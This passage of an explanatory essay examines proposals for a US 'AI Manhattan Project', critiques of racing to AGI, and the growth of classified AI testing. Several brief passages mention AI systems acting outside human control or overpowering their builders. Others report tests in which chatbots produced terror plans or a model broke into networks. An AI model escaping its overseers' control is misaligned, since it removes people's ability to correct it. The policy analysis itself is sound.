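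Aschenbrenner considers a safety treaty and dismisses it as "fanciful". He argues that any two governments that took AGI seriously enough to sign would also see that a few months' lead might be decisive, so each would be tempted to cheat and would expect the other to. His alternative resembles Amodei's entente strategy. The democracies would win a wide lead, use part of it to work on safety, and then make other countries an offer. He compares this to the nuclear nonproliferation regime and calls it the only path that has worked. One of the studies that Hatz reviews instead reads the nuclear history as a case where an offer made from a position of dominance failed. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have put atomic energy under international control, because it saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance. The nonproliferation treaty became possible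 only after both superpowers could destroy each other.

The last step is a government takeover, which *Situational Awareness* describes in *IV. The Project*. In its forecast, AI systems keep improving until a frightening demonstration, perhaps of a novice making a bioweapon, convinces Washington that AGI is close. By 2027 or 2028, the leading laboratories merge more or less voluntarily, Congress appropriates trillions of dollars, and a few hundred researchers move to a secure site. Aschenbrenner expected this to resemble the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin more than outright nationalization. Apart from preventing theft, his main reason for government control was that no chief executive should command the most powerful weapon in history. He also thought a merged project could delay a dangerous training run, which competing companies might not dare to do.

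He insisted that his main claim "is not normative, but descriptive". Yet one section of the chapter is titled "Why The Project is the only way", and he added that if the project was coming anyway, starting earlier seemed better. He did not know whether the government would be competent, and he suggested that the Senate confirm the main officials, because Congress and even the vice president had known nothing of the first Manhattan Project.

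### The Commission's recommendation

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), a panel of appointees that advises Congress, put the idea first among its recommendations for the year. USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024) recommends that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" an AGI capability.

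The definition of AGI that follows covers systems "as good as or better than" people in all cognitive domains, which would also "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". The first half matches the usual meaning of AGI, but the second is closer to superintelligence, so Congress could not have told from the text when the program had succeeded. USCC's *Recommendations*, on the Commission's website, has "usurp" where the report has "surpass".

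The Commission wanted Congress to let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies, and to provide the money. It also wanted the secretary of defense to give AI equipment a "DX Rating", the government's highest priority for orders, which would require suppliers such as chipmakers and turbine manufacturers to fill those orders before any others. Despite the Manhattan Project name, this is a procurement program. The recommendation doesn't mention merging laboratories, secrecy or any work on safety, which makes it both milder and less careful than Aschenbrenner's version.

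The evidence for the recommendation looks weak, at least in the Commission's own summary. USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) lists the chapter's key findings, and none of them mentions AGI or a Chinese program to build it. The findings on AI are fairly reassuring: the United States led in models and total computing power, and it and its partners led in advanced chips, while China was having "mixed success". The chapter also attributes some of China's difficulties to the inefficiency of state-directed innovation. This is an awkward basis for recommending a central program, since the United States led without one and central planning was partly what held China back. The Commission could answer that leads don't last and that being first matters more here than elsewhere. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, argued along these lines that the first countries to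 exploit rapid technological change have often shifted the balance of power. That is a reason to stay ahead, but it doesn't show that a government program is the way to do it.

The chapter drew on a February 2024 hearing, consultations and published research. CSET's *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition*, testimony to the hearing's second panel, covered Chinese AI investment, the main institutions, China's own AI rules and the effect of American limits on investment. These subjects are useful but have little bearing on whether to race for AGI. The full annual report drew on six hearings and 59 witnesses, according to USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), but most of them dealt with other subjects, such as trade, Taiwan and the Middle East.

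The commissioners fit the securitization charge better than Aschenbrenner does, though not perfectly:

- Robin Cleveland, the chairman, had worked for Senator Mitch McConnell, who hired her in 1984.
- Randall Schriver had been a Navy intelligence officer and ran Asia policy at the Pentagon in the first Trump administration.
- Aaron Friedberg, a Princeton professor, had worked on national security for Vice President Dick Cheney.
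- Michael Kuiken had advised Senate Democrats on defense and national security.
- Michael Wessel, who co-chaired the February hearing, came from Democratic politics and trade policy.
- Helberg, the other co-chair, had worked at Google and was a senior adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, a software company with large defense contracts.

Schriver is clearly a national security veteran, and Friedberg and Kuiken probably count. But Cleveland (2024) said in *Opening Statement of Robin Cleveland, Chairman* that the commissioners approved the report unanimously, so the trade specialists voted for it too. Congressional leaders, not the AI risk field, choose the commissioners, and the Commission was known for hardline positions on China long before it took an interest in AGI.

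The belief that AGI was near was new, and it was one of the ideas that Washington had taken up from the AI world. *America's Superintelligence Project* says that people in Silicon Valley had discussed a Manhattan Project for superintelligence for years before Aschenbrenner's essay made the idea mainstream. The Commission made its recommendation five months after the essay appeared. The timing doesn't prove influence, but any influence would have run from AI researchers to security officials, opposite to the direction that critics of the veterans describe.

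### Arguments against the project

Gideon Futerman's *Against Aschenbrenner* (2024) applies securitization theory to the essay. Like Leicht, Futerman thinks such predictions help to bring about what they describe, because officials who come to see AGI as a national weapon will treat it as one. To show how much labels affect a country's response, he gives the example of a power plant near a border whose pollution kills ten people a year in the neighboring country. Nobody would expect that country to bomb the plant, but if a missile killed five of its people, it would consider bombing the launch site. Futerman argues that Aschenbrenner chose the national security label without seriously considering the alternative that Sears described, in which AI threatens humanity as a whole.

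Futerman also finds Aschenbrenner inconsistent about risk. Aschenbrenner is pessimistic about reaching an agreement with China, yet optimistic that a nuclear power about to lose its deterrent would not start a war to save it. I think this is the better half of the critique, and it doesn't depend on securitization theory.

Readers noticed a flaw in the historical half of Futerman's argument. He relied on Sears's finding that national securitization leads to "macrosecuritization failure", but the definition of that failure includes failing to deal with the threat, so part of the conclusion was true by definition. Futerman conceded that his wording was poor and the definition slippery. Another reader accepted that Aschenbrenner had ignored alternatives but saw no proof that they would work.

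Corin Katzke and Futerman made a tighter argument in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025). They accept the premises of those who want to race, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage and that governments know it, but argue that these premises also count against racing. A rival that expects permanent defeat has a strong reason to attack first. A system able to overpower a foreign military might also be able to overpower its builders, especially if they built it in a hurry. If the builders did keep control, a few officials would hold more power than any democracy has ever allowed.

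Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two governments face a trust dilemma, in which each would hold back if it expected the other to. The situation is usually described as a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is the better choice whatever the other side does. To illustrate the difference, suppose a government values restraint by both sides at 4, racing alone at 3, a race between both at 1, and holding back alone at 0. If it thinks the rival will hold back with probability *p*, the expected value of restraint is 4*p* and that of racing is 3*p* + (1 − *p*) = 2*p* + 1. Restraint is better whenever *p* is above one half, so inspections that raise confidence could end the race. But if the government values racing alone at 5, the expected value of racing is 4*p* + 1, which is always more than 4*p*, so greater trust would not make restraint the better choice.

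The disagreement is therefore about whether winning alone is better than nobody racing. Aschenbrenner values racing alone more highly because he thinks a wide lead makes victory fairly safe. Katzke and Futerman value it less because they think the winner faces the risk of war, loss of control and tyranny. Even if Katzke and Futerman are right about the payoffs, someone has to raise *p* above the threshold, and Aschenbrenner's point about cheating fully applies there.

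In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research group in Oxford, argued tentatively against merging Western laboratories into a single project. A merger would stop the laboratories from racing one another, but it might also alarm China into racing harder. One project would be easier to guard than several, but it would be a more tempting target, and a visible national effort would show foreign spies where to look. Davidson and Hadshar found the net effect on both racing and security unclear. They opposed the merger on the concentration of power, because competing companies and the government check one another to some degree, and a single project would remove most of those checks. Aschenbrenner's argument for a government chain of command rested on the fear that a chief executive could overthrow the government. Davidson and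 Hadshar worried instead about what the head of the government's own project, or the president, could do with no rival left.

Others have treated the project as a real possibility and tried to make it safer. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes that such a project keep checking whether it can control what it builds and remain able to abandon the rush to AGI. Technical staff as well as leaders could trigger an emergency pause, and whistleblowers would have stronger protection. These are sensible precautions if the project happens, though such papers are also part of the feedback loop Leicht described.

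The most prominent rejection came from people who still treated AI as a national security issue. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) is by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive who chaired the National Security Commission on AI; and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI. They argued that a Manhattan Project could not be kept secret and that rivals would respond to it. They proposed a form of deterrence instead, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. As Hatz explains, it adapts the logic of mutual assured destruction. Each great power can attack the computing infrastructure that the others need, so none expects a unilateral push for superintelligence to go unchallenged. The other two parts of the plan are keeping dangerous AI away from rogue actors and using AI to strengthen American competitiveness.

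This proposal shows that AI can be securitized without a race to AGI. But threatening to sabotage data centers is still a militarized approach, and it works only if each side can tell how close the others are to superintelligence. An intelligence agency that mistakes an ordinary new data center for a bid for superintelligence could start a war. None of the three had a career in defense or intelligence, although Schmidt and Wang had both worked closely with the Pentagon.

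### What security professionals at RAND wrote

If a security career were enough to make someone defend an AI Manhattan Project, one would expect to find defenders at RAND. Its analysts have written at length about AGI, partly with money from Open Philanthropy and other donors worried about AI risk, but their best-known work covers many dangers without focusing on a race.

Jim Mitre, a former Pentagon strategist, and Joel Predd set the agenda in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025). The problems are:

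1. AGI might give its first owner a sudden and decisive "wonder weapon".
2. It might shift power among countries more gradually, through their economies and institutions.
3. It might let people without expertise build weapons of mass destruction.
4. AI systems might act as agents in their own right, outside human control.
5. The pursuit of AGI might itself cause instability, including war, whether or not anyone succeeds.

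Only the first two problems give a government much reason to be first. The third and fourth are close to the AI risk field's original worries, and a crash program could easily make the fifth worse. Judged by this list, Aschenbrenner's plan does best on the wonder weapon and worst on instability. Mitre also wrote an article with Colin Kahl, formerly the Pentagon's top policy official, that described five separate AI races between the United States and China, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of a single finish line.

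The 2025 volume with Perry World House, which Mitre and Predd helped edit, includes opposing views on how fast the race to AGI should go. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist and Air Force veteran, thinks the most dangerous time is the period before AGI arrives, when governments can't tell what their rivals have, and that a faster, more transparent race could shorten it. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, thinks speed is the danger because competitors are already cutting corners on safety and security. As the critics would predict, the military veteran favors going faster while the former OpenAI employee favors slowing down, but Kreps's goal is to avoid war, not to beat China. The editors note that competition may destroy the transparency her argument relies on.

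The RAND analyst Karl Mueller stresses that even false beliefs can cause a war. Fearon may be right that AGI can't disarm a nuclear power, but a leader who thinks it can might still strike first. Mueller identifies three ways to prevent such an attack: making it fail, threatening retaliation, and offering the rival something better. He argues that threats work poorly here because sabotage or a cyberattack may leave no clear culprit to retaliate against. This is also a difficulty for Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, since governments won't know whom to deter if they are all secretly sabotaging one another's laboratories.

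The contributors broadly agree that traditional arms control is a poor fit for AGI. Inspectors can count missiles, but military and civilian AI often look identical, so checking AI systems would expose a country's commercial and military secrets. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe therefore propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI distinguishable from civilian AI, for instance through special hardware or watermarks, and reward compliant companies with market access. According to the editors' summary, none of the volume's five papers calls for a national crash program.

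The papers do not establish that security professionals oppose the project, because RAND and Perry World House chose the contributors, and most of those who wrote papers are academics. But if a recruitment drive had turned the field toward a Manhattan Project, there should be more evidence of it at the institution that received $32 million of the money.

### The scale of a project, and what governments did

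Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated the size of such an effort in *How Big Could an "AI Manhattan Project" Get?* (2025). If the government pooled American computing power and spent as large a share of national income as the Apollo program did at its peak, the project could train a model with roughly 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027, about 10,000 times as many as GPT-4 took. That share, about 0.8 percent, comes to some $240 billion a year in an American economy of around $30 trillion.

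The estimate assumes that chipmakers can deliver, that the government can secure several gigawatts of electricity, perhaps by using emergency powers, and that the project uses its machines for a single enormous training run. It is an upper range for what a determined government could do, not a forecast. It also doesn't measure what the model could do, which depends on algorithms and data as well as computing power. The sum is less unusual than it sounds, since Stargate's private backers announced $500 billion. The power to merge what competing companies own might be more distinctive to a state project than the money.

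Congress has not funded such a project. The Commission's recommendations are "often not acted upon", according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Repealing PNTR, Eliminating De Minimis Among China Commission Recommendations*. The commissioners kept promoting the proposal, and Schriver and Kuiken discussed it the following February in Axios' *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), when both parties wanted to outcompete China and neither the administration nor Congress planned much regulation.

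The nearest thing to an official AI Manhattan Project is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump created by executive order in November 2025. The order compares the mission to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition, but the mission otherwise has little in common with the earlier proposals. The order requires the Department of Energy, some of whose national laboratories grew out of the original project, to connect its supercomputers and the government's scientific data in one platform and to use AI there to speed up research in fields such as fusion, new materials and biotechnology.

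| | Aschenbrenner's Project | The Commission's program | Genesis Mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Superintelligence before the authoritarian states | AGI before China | Faster scientific discovery |
| Who does the work | Merged laboratories under government direction | Private companies under government contracts | National laboratories with company and university partners |
| Money | Trillions from Congress | Multiyear contracts, amount not stated | No new money in the order itself |
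| Effect on AI companies | They stop competing | They get priority for supplies | They stay independent and can join as partners |

The government did not take over a laboratory or set out to build AGI in secret. A critic could still object that the comparison with the Manhattan Project leads the public to think of AI as a wartime effort, and that the platform could later serve another purpose. That is possible, and the order does present the mission as part of a race for technological dominance.

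Aschenbrenner's political predictions have so far been much less accurate than his technical ones. According to Dubach, as of May 2026 the laboratories had not merged, Congress had not appropriated trillions, the democracies had not formed a coordinated coalition, and the government had not used the Defense Production Act, the law behind DX ratings, for such a project. Export controls had loosened, although the essay called for tightening them. Dubach treats this assessment as provisional because Aschenbrenner gave the government until 2027 or 2028.

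## Clearances, classification and secrecy

Secrecy has entered American AI policy, although no government has announced a secret AI Manhattan Project. Under Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) now decides which AI models are "covered frontier models", based on a classified test of their hacking abilities. The NSA breaks foreign codes and protects the government's most sensitive networks. Companies and safety researchers also keep many of the secrets in AI, and some were doing so before national security veterans arrived. But critics of the field's security turn tend to see secrecy as a habit the veterans brought.

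### How a clearance works

To get an American security clearance, a person must be sponsored by a federal agency, or by a contractor that already does classified work, for a job that requires one. The candidate fills in a long questionnaire about past addresses, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts and drug use. Investigators, mostly from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, check the answers against records and may interview neighbors and colleagues. Officials then weigh the results under 13 guidelines, including ones on foreign influence, money troubles and criminal conduct. Automated checks continue for as long as the person holds the clearance.

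Clearance levels match classification levels. Officials mark information Confidential if its release could damage national security, Secret if the damage could be serious, and Top Secret if it could be exceptionally grave. Access to information about intelligence sources and nuclear weapon designs requires further approvals.

A person with a clearance can see a secret only if whoever controls it decides that they need to know it for their work. A former intelligence officer who joins a think tank therefore brings knowledge from her old job, friends in government and an understanding of how it works, but normally has no access to current secrets. She regains access only if a new sponsor gives her a reason to have it. This limits both what an AI organization gains by hiring her and how much secret information she can bring into its discussions.

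For life, national security veterans must keep the secrets they learned, and those who had access to the most sensitive intelligence must let the government review any writing that touches on it before publication. In 1980 the Supreme Court awarded the government everything the former CIA officer Frank Snepp had earned from a book about the fall of Saigon because he had published it without review, even though the government didn't claim that it contained secrets. A federal appeals court ruled in 2021 against five other former public servants who had challenged the review system. An agency may therefore have reviewed a veteran's article on Chinese military AI before it was published, and readers can't see what the reviewers removed. Even a veteran who thinks the government hides too much has to submit the draft.

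The clearance system shuts out foreign nationals almost completely. A noncitizen with a rare skill can sometimes get limited access to particular information, but not a full clearance, and a citizen with close relatives abroad may face a longer and less certain investigation. The Biden White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as NSM-25, made the entry of highly skilled foreign AI workers a national security priority because immigrants had done so much to build the industry. It also told agencies to use faster clearance procedures, where appropriate, to fill their AI jobs, but these don't help researchers who aren't eligible. The government therefore wanted people in American laboratories whom it could not clear for classified tests of the models they built.

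### Four kinds of secrecy

People who complain about secrecy in AI may mean any of four practices.

| Practice | What outsiders can't get | Who withholds it | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| State classification | Information whose release could harm national security | Authorized federal officials | A presidential order or the Atomic Energy Act, with criminal penalties for many leaks |
| Trade secrecy | Algorithms, training data, research plans | Companies | Employment contracts and trade secret law |
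| Withholding of hazardous research | Details that would help someone cause harm | Researchers or their institutions | Their own judgment or policy |
| Restricted access to models | The use of a model, even if everyone knows it exists | Developers, sometimes because a government asks or orders them to | Contracts, terms of service, export controls |

Trade secret law protects a company's information only if the company takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, so publishing a method gives up that protection. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, its technical report left out the model's size, its hardware and the computing power used to train it. OpenAI gave two reasons, competition and safety, and outsiders can't tell how much each one mattered.

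In November 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, withheld hazardous details from a public report on whether four commercial chatbots would help plan terrorist attacks. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* describes how GAO staff tested the chatbots covertly. GAO published the number of tests, the types of attack and its conclusions, but not the prompts, the instructions the models gave or which model received which scenario. Readers can't repeat the test, but they know roughly how GAO ran it, and a GAO official has explained it on the record.

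Restricted access can keep out even a close ally. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced models before release under voluntary agreements with their developers. In September 2026 it disclosed that nobody outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. According to reports that month, the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British testers until American officials had reviewed them. In October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute could test the latest models after all. He didn't sound sure this would last, saying that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome."

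The US government could keep a model from the British without classifying it. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that the Trump administration had earlier blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to foreign nationals. Such restrictions probably affected more safety researchers in 2026 than classification did, and a critic who looks only at classification would miss them.

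### What the government can classify

President Obama's 2009 order on classification, Executive Order 13526, covers only information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it. It also bars officials from classifying basic scientific research that has no clear connection to national security. An official therefore can't simply classify a start-up's algorithm. But the government could hire the start-up and classify the work it does under the contract. Any president can also rewrite the order without congressional approval.

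The Atomic Energy Act goes much further, treating all information about the design of atomic weapons as "Restricted Data" unless the government has declassified it, no matter who thought of it. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because nobody has to classify it. In 1979 the government sued under the act to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, though its writer had pieced it together without access to secrets. A judge blocked publication for months, but the government dropped the case after others published similar information. No higher court has settled whether the doctrine is compatible with freedom of speech.

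An AI model can combine public facts much as that writer did. If it works out a real detail of a weapon design, the act arguably makes its answer secret at once, even though nobody with a clearance took part. In NSM-25 the Biden White House told the Department of Energy, which looks after the nuclear arsenal, to recommend any corrective action needed to prevent "unauthorized disclosure of restricted data". A filter on the model's answers would be a mild remedy. Claiming that the trained model itself contains Restricted Data would be far more drastic, and hardly practical for a model that people around the world have already downloaded.

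The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the Patent Office order an inventor to keep an invention secret if a defense agency thinks disclosure would harm national security, even if the inventor took no government money. Orders last a year and are renewable, and roughly 6,000 have been in force in recent years. Inventors who disobey can lose their patents and go to prison, while those who comply can ask for compensation. The act is poorly suited to hiding AI research because the process starts with a patent application, and a laboratory can post its method online or keep it as a trade secret without filing one.

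These limits make one well-known story about AI and secrecy harder to believe. In late 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen said on Bari Weiss's podcast that Biden officials had told him they wanted a few large companies to run AI under close government control. When he objected that nobody could restrict mathematics taught in universities everywhere, he said, they replied that the government had classified whole areas of physics during the Cold War and could do the same to the mathematics behind AI.

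Former Biden officials have disputed Andreessen's account of what they wanted. He invests in the kind of start-up that such a policy would ruin. The administration's public decisions also don't fit his account well. In July 2024, a Commerce Department agency recommended against restricting open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, based on the evidence then available. An official may well have brought up nuclear physics, perhaps as a precedent for an extreme case. But classifying AI mathematics in general would take a new law. It would also be far harder than classifying bomb designs, which few people knew in 1946, because undergraduates already learn the algebra and calculus behind AI from textbooks. The government could more plausibly keep new methods secret at companies that agreed to cooperate.

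### Classified tests from 2024 to 2026

NSM-25 came with a classified annex. The public part runs to nearly 40 pages, according to CSIS's *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, but describes the annex only as covering sensitive national security issues, including adversaries' use of AI. Officials told reporters that the annex dealt mainly with threats from adversaries, SpaceDaily reported at the time. Outsiders therefore can't say whether the annex contained anything about racing China to AGI, and neither critics nor defenders should rely on it as evidence.

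In the public part, the Biden White House divided the testing of AI models by classification:

- The AI Safety Institute, a civilian body in the Commerce Department, would lead voluntary unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and for the ability of AI systems to act on their own.
- The NSA would develop classified tests of whether a model could speed up hacking.
- The Department of Energy would develop nuclear and radiological tests, some of them classified.
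- Several agencies would plan classified tests for chemical and biological threats within 210 days, and the Department of Energy would start a pilot project to run such tests.

It makes sense to classify a test about nuclear weapons, because testers need the correct answers to grade a model's, and publishing those answers could be more dangerous than the model. The memorandum also asked for safeguards so that nobody would mistake the chemical and biological tests for weapons development. Jason Matheny used to ask a similar question at IARPA about how foreign intelligence might misread a program.

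Few people would see the results. Agencies had to share them with the AI Safety Institute within 30 days, as far as classification allowed. Both the institute and the Department of Energy had to report to the president at least once a year, and the institute would tell developers about serious dangers in their own models. These provisions did not require anyone to release a public version of any classified finding.

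In June 2026 the Trump administration replaced these rules with *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinded NSM-25 and promised a new classified annex within 90 days, by September 3. It ordered the NSA and the director of national intelligence to submit standard methods for testing AI used in national security, "at appropriate classification levels", for review before publication "where appropriate". The government's testing methods may therefore stay secret along with the results. The memorandum also offers willing AI companies help with vetting their personnel. If many accept, employees who never handle government secrets could face something like a clearance investigation.

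Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed three days before the memorandum, gives the NSA's director the final decision on which models cross the threshold, after consulting other officials, according to the Federal Register text. Companies that choose to take part give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, on terms that can include nondisclosure. The order rules out mandatory licensing. An earlier draft had asked for 90 days of access, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. In the same article, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute warned that officials, who help choose the trusted partners, could use that role against companies that had quarreled with the administration.

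NSM-25 made the civilian institute the developers' main contact, with classified tests meant to complement its work. The 2026 order gives the main decision to the NSA, and the civilian standards agency is one of several that officials consult. By Leicht's definition, AI has become more securitized, at least for hacking, although companies can still decline to take part.

The order requires a classified benchmark, but the administration also kept quiet about parts of the arrangement that the order did not tell it to classify, such as how companies sign up. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that officials met their August 1 deadline for the voluntary framework but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it. In September, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026)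 reported a lawsuit against federal agencies and allegations that the secrecy could hide corruption. The administration's silence makes these allegations hard to rebut. In June, *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) had granted that few people would object to the order's cybersecurity measures on their own.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluations. These centers already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and they don't depend on money from AI developers. They do depend on the government, though, often on the same agencies whose work they would be checking.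 They could find technical errors, but they are less likely to report findings that embarrass a sponsor, and the public still might not hear what they found.

Developers can publish a test's results while keeping its questions secret. In October 2026 Scale AI announced DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that it developed with the government's civilian AI testing center. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, the company withholds the data so that models can't learn the answers in training. Scale still described the subjects of the questions and reported that about 30 models averaged roughly 50 percent accuracy, with the best at about 67 percent. The NSA could publish similar figures without revealing its questions, unless the scores themselves would reveal which targets American hackers can reach.

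### From a classified test to a public claim

In the summer of 2026 the Pentagon was in a dispute with Anthropic over limits the company wanted to place on military use of its AI. In mid-July the Air Force told contractors to remove Anthropic's products from software for weapons and control systems by September 1. Less than a month later it told them they could ignore the instruction for now. Vanguardia's *EU busca el dominio de la IA militar* reports these events and cites unnamed current and former officials who said the government was testing whether Anthropic's Mythos model could break into heavily protected foreign networks. A recently retired senior official compared giving up Mythos to unilateral disarmament.

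A claim like this loses information at every step on its way to the public:

1. Testers choose the target, give the model tools and record what it does. Outsiders don't know whether the target was a real network or a copy, how many attempts the model made or how much a person helped.
2. Analysts judge whether the result matters. That depends on how skilled human hackers, or another company's model, would have done on the same target, and outsiders have no such comparison.
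3. Officials use the finding in an argument about policy, in this case whether the government can do without Anthropic.
4. Some of them talk to reporters, who can check whether several sources agree but can't examine the data.

An official could truthfully say that Mythos can break into protected networks whether it had succeeded in 2 of 40 attempts or in 30, but only the higher success rate would make it a dependable weapon. Officials who want to keep using Mythos also have more reason to mention a good result than a bad one.

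The claim may still be true. Tom's Hardware reports that an earlier version of Mythos found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, so the evidence for its general skill does not rest on anonymous officials. But the comparison with disarmament depends on how much worse the alternatives are, and the public evidence does not show that. Congress's intelligence committees could ask for those figures, since members of Congress do not need clearances, though their staff do. Everyone else has to either trust the officials or disregard their claim.

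### Who brought the secrecy in

The AI risk field had its own tradition of keeping dangerous ideas private. In 2011 Nick Bostrom, one of its founding thinkers, published a paper on "information hazards", true information that can cause harm when it spreads. In November 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that had worked on AI risk since the 2000s, announced that most of its new research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Its leaders feared that a good idea about how AI systems work might help others build dangerous ones sooner. They also wanted researchers to be able to pursue ideas without first worrying about whether they could safely share them. The institute was a group of mathematicians and programmers, and it adopted the policy without persuasion from the Pentagon.

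OpenAI wrote in its April 2018 charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text, but released only a small version because it worried about spam and fake news. It released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, after saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. CSET had opened only a month before the GPT-2 announcement, so it is unlikely to have caused OpenAI's decision to withhold the full model.

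Security professionals had some part in these discussions. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a widely read report of February 2018, recommended that AI researchers consider publishing less about dangerous work. Its 26 authors included Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger and Pentagon official, alongside Dario Amodei, Helen Toner and several Oxford researchers. But the lead authors came from the AI risk field, and much of the advice came from computer security, where researchers often give a company time to fix a flaw before they publish it. Scharre's name on the report is evidence that he cooperated with the AI researchers, but not that he changed anyone's mind.

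The field therefore can't blame veterans for its willingness to keep secrets, but classification works differently from the field's own secrecy. OpenAI could release GPT-2 once its fears had faded. A researcher with a clearance who comes to think that a secret finding is harmless, or wrong, has to ask the government to release it and can go to prison for releasing it without permission. Veterans are used to these rules, and their presence may make the field more willing to accept classified tests. There is little public evidence either way, but comparing how organizations with many former officials and those with few responded to the 2026 order could provide some.

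### What cleared staff can learn

People with clearances can learn things that bear directly on AI risk, such as which foreign agencies are trying to steal models or whether a model's answer about a weapon is correct. In IBM's *White House order creates classified benchmark for advanced AI models*, Chris Lehane of OpenAI argues for cooperation on this basis, saying the government has "unique visibility into security threats" and access to classified systems that companies lack. Lehane speaks for a company that wants good relations with the government, but he is right about what the government knows.

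Classified information can also correct race framing. An AI policy group with no cleared staff would have had trouble checking Sam Altman's 2017 claim about a Chinese AGI project, for which intelligence agencies reportedly found no evidence. But a cleared analyst who learns that a threat is exaggerated may be able to tell only other cleared people, while the public keeps hearing the exaggerated version.

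Access to secret information can also make people stop learning from those without it. Daniel Ellsberg, the RAND analyst who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, recalled warning Henry Kissinger about this in 1968, when Kissinger was about to enter the White House. Ellsberg told him that he would first feel like a fool for having written about his subjects without the secret information, and would then come to see everyone else without it as a fool and stop learning from them. This would be a serious loss in AI, because much of the best knowledge about how models behave is held in companies and universities, often by people who can't get clearances. A policy group could reduce the danger by having a few staff with clearances while the rest work only from public material, as long as nobody is allowed to win an argument by hinting at secret information.

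### The dispute over cryptography

The government had a similar conflict with university researchers in the 1970s over cryptography, the science of codes. Until then the NSA had employed most of the country's experts. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford described public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate secretly without first sharing a key. The next year an NSA employee, writing as a private citizen, warned a professional society that publishing or presenting such work might break arms export rules. Hellman spoke at a conference that autumn anyway. On a lawyer's advice he also presented two students' work, because the university could defend a professor more easily than a student.

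In 1978 the government issued secrecy orders under the Invention Secrecy Act to George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin who had applied for a patent on an encryption device, and to a group in Seattle that had invented a voice scrambler. Both orders caused a public outcry, and the government withdrew them within months. The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then tried persuasion. In 1981 a committee of academics and officials recommended, over Davida's dissent, that researchers voluntarily send their papers to the agency before publication. Many researchers cooperated, the agency asked for few changes, and open cryptography flourished.

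The quarrel over the Data Encryption Standard, a code that the government adopted in 1977 for banks and other civilian users, is the best test of what secrecy did. IBM had designed the code with advice from the NSA, and outsiders had two complaints:

- **The key was too short.** At 56 bits, the code had 2⁵⁶ possible keys, or about 72 quadrillion. Diffie and Hellman estimated that a $20 million machine could try them all in about a day. Eight more bits would have made the same search take 256 times as long.
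- **The NSA might have planted a weakness.** The code relied on tables for scrambling data, and IBM and the NSA would not explain how they had chosen them.

Critics of the Data Encryption Standard were right that its key was too short. In 1998 a civil liberties group built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a key in under three days. But the critics were wrong to suspect that the code's tables had been weakened. Around 1990 two Israeli researchers, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, published a powerful new way to attack codes and found that this code resisted it surprisingly well. In 1994 an IBM designer explained that his team had known of the attack since 1974, had strengthened the tables against it and had kept quiet after discussing it with the NSA. Outsiders needed about two decades to establish that the key was too weak and that the government's secret knowledge had helped make the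 tables stronger.

Secrecy also gave governments a shorter lead than officials might have hoped. British government cryptographers discovered public-key methods in the early 1970s, and academics found them independently within a few years, although the British work stayed classified until 1997.

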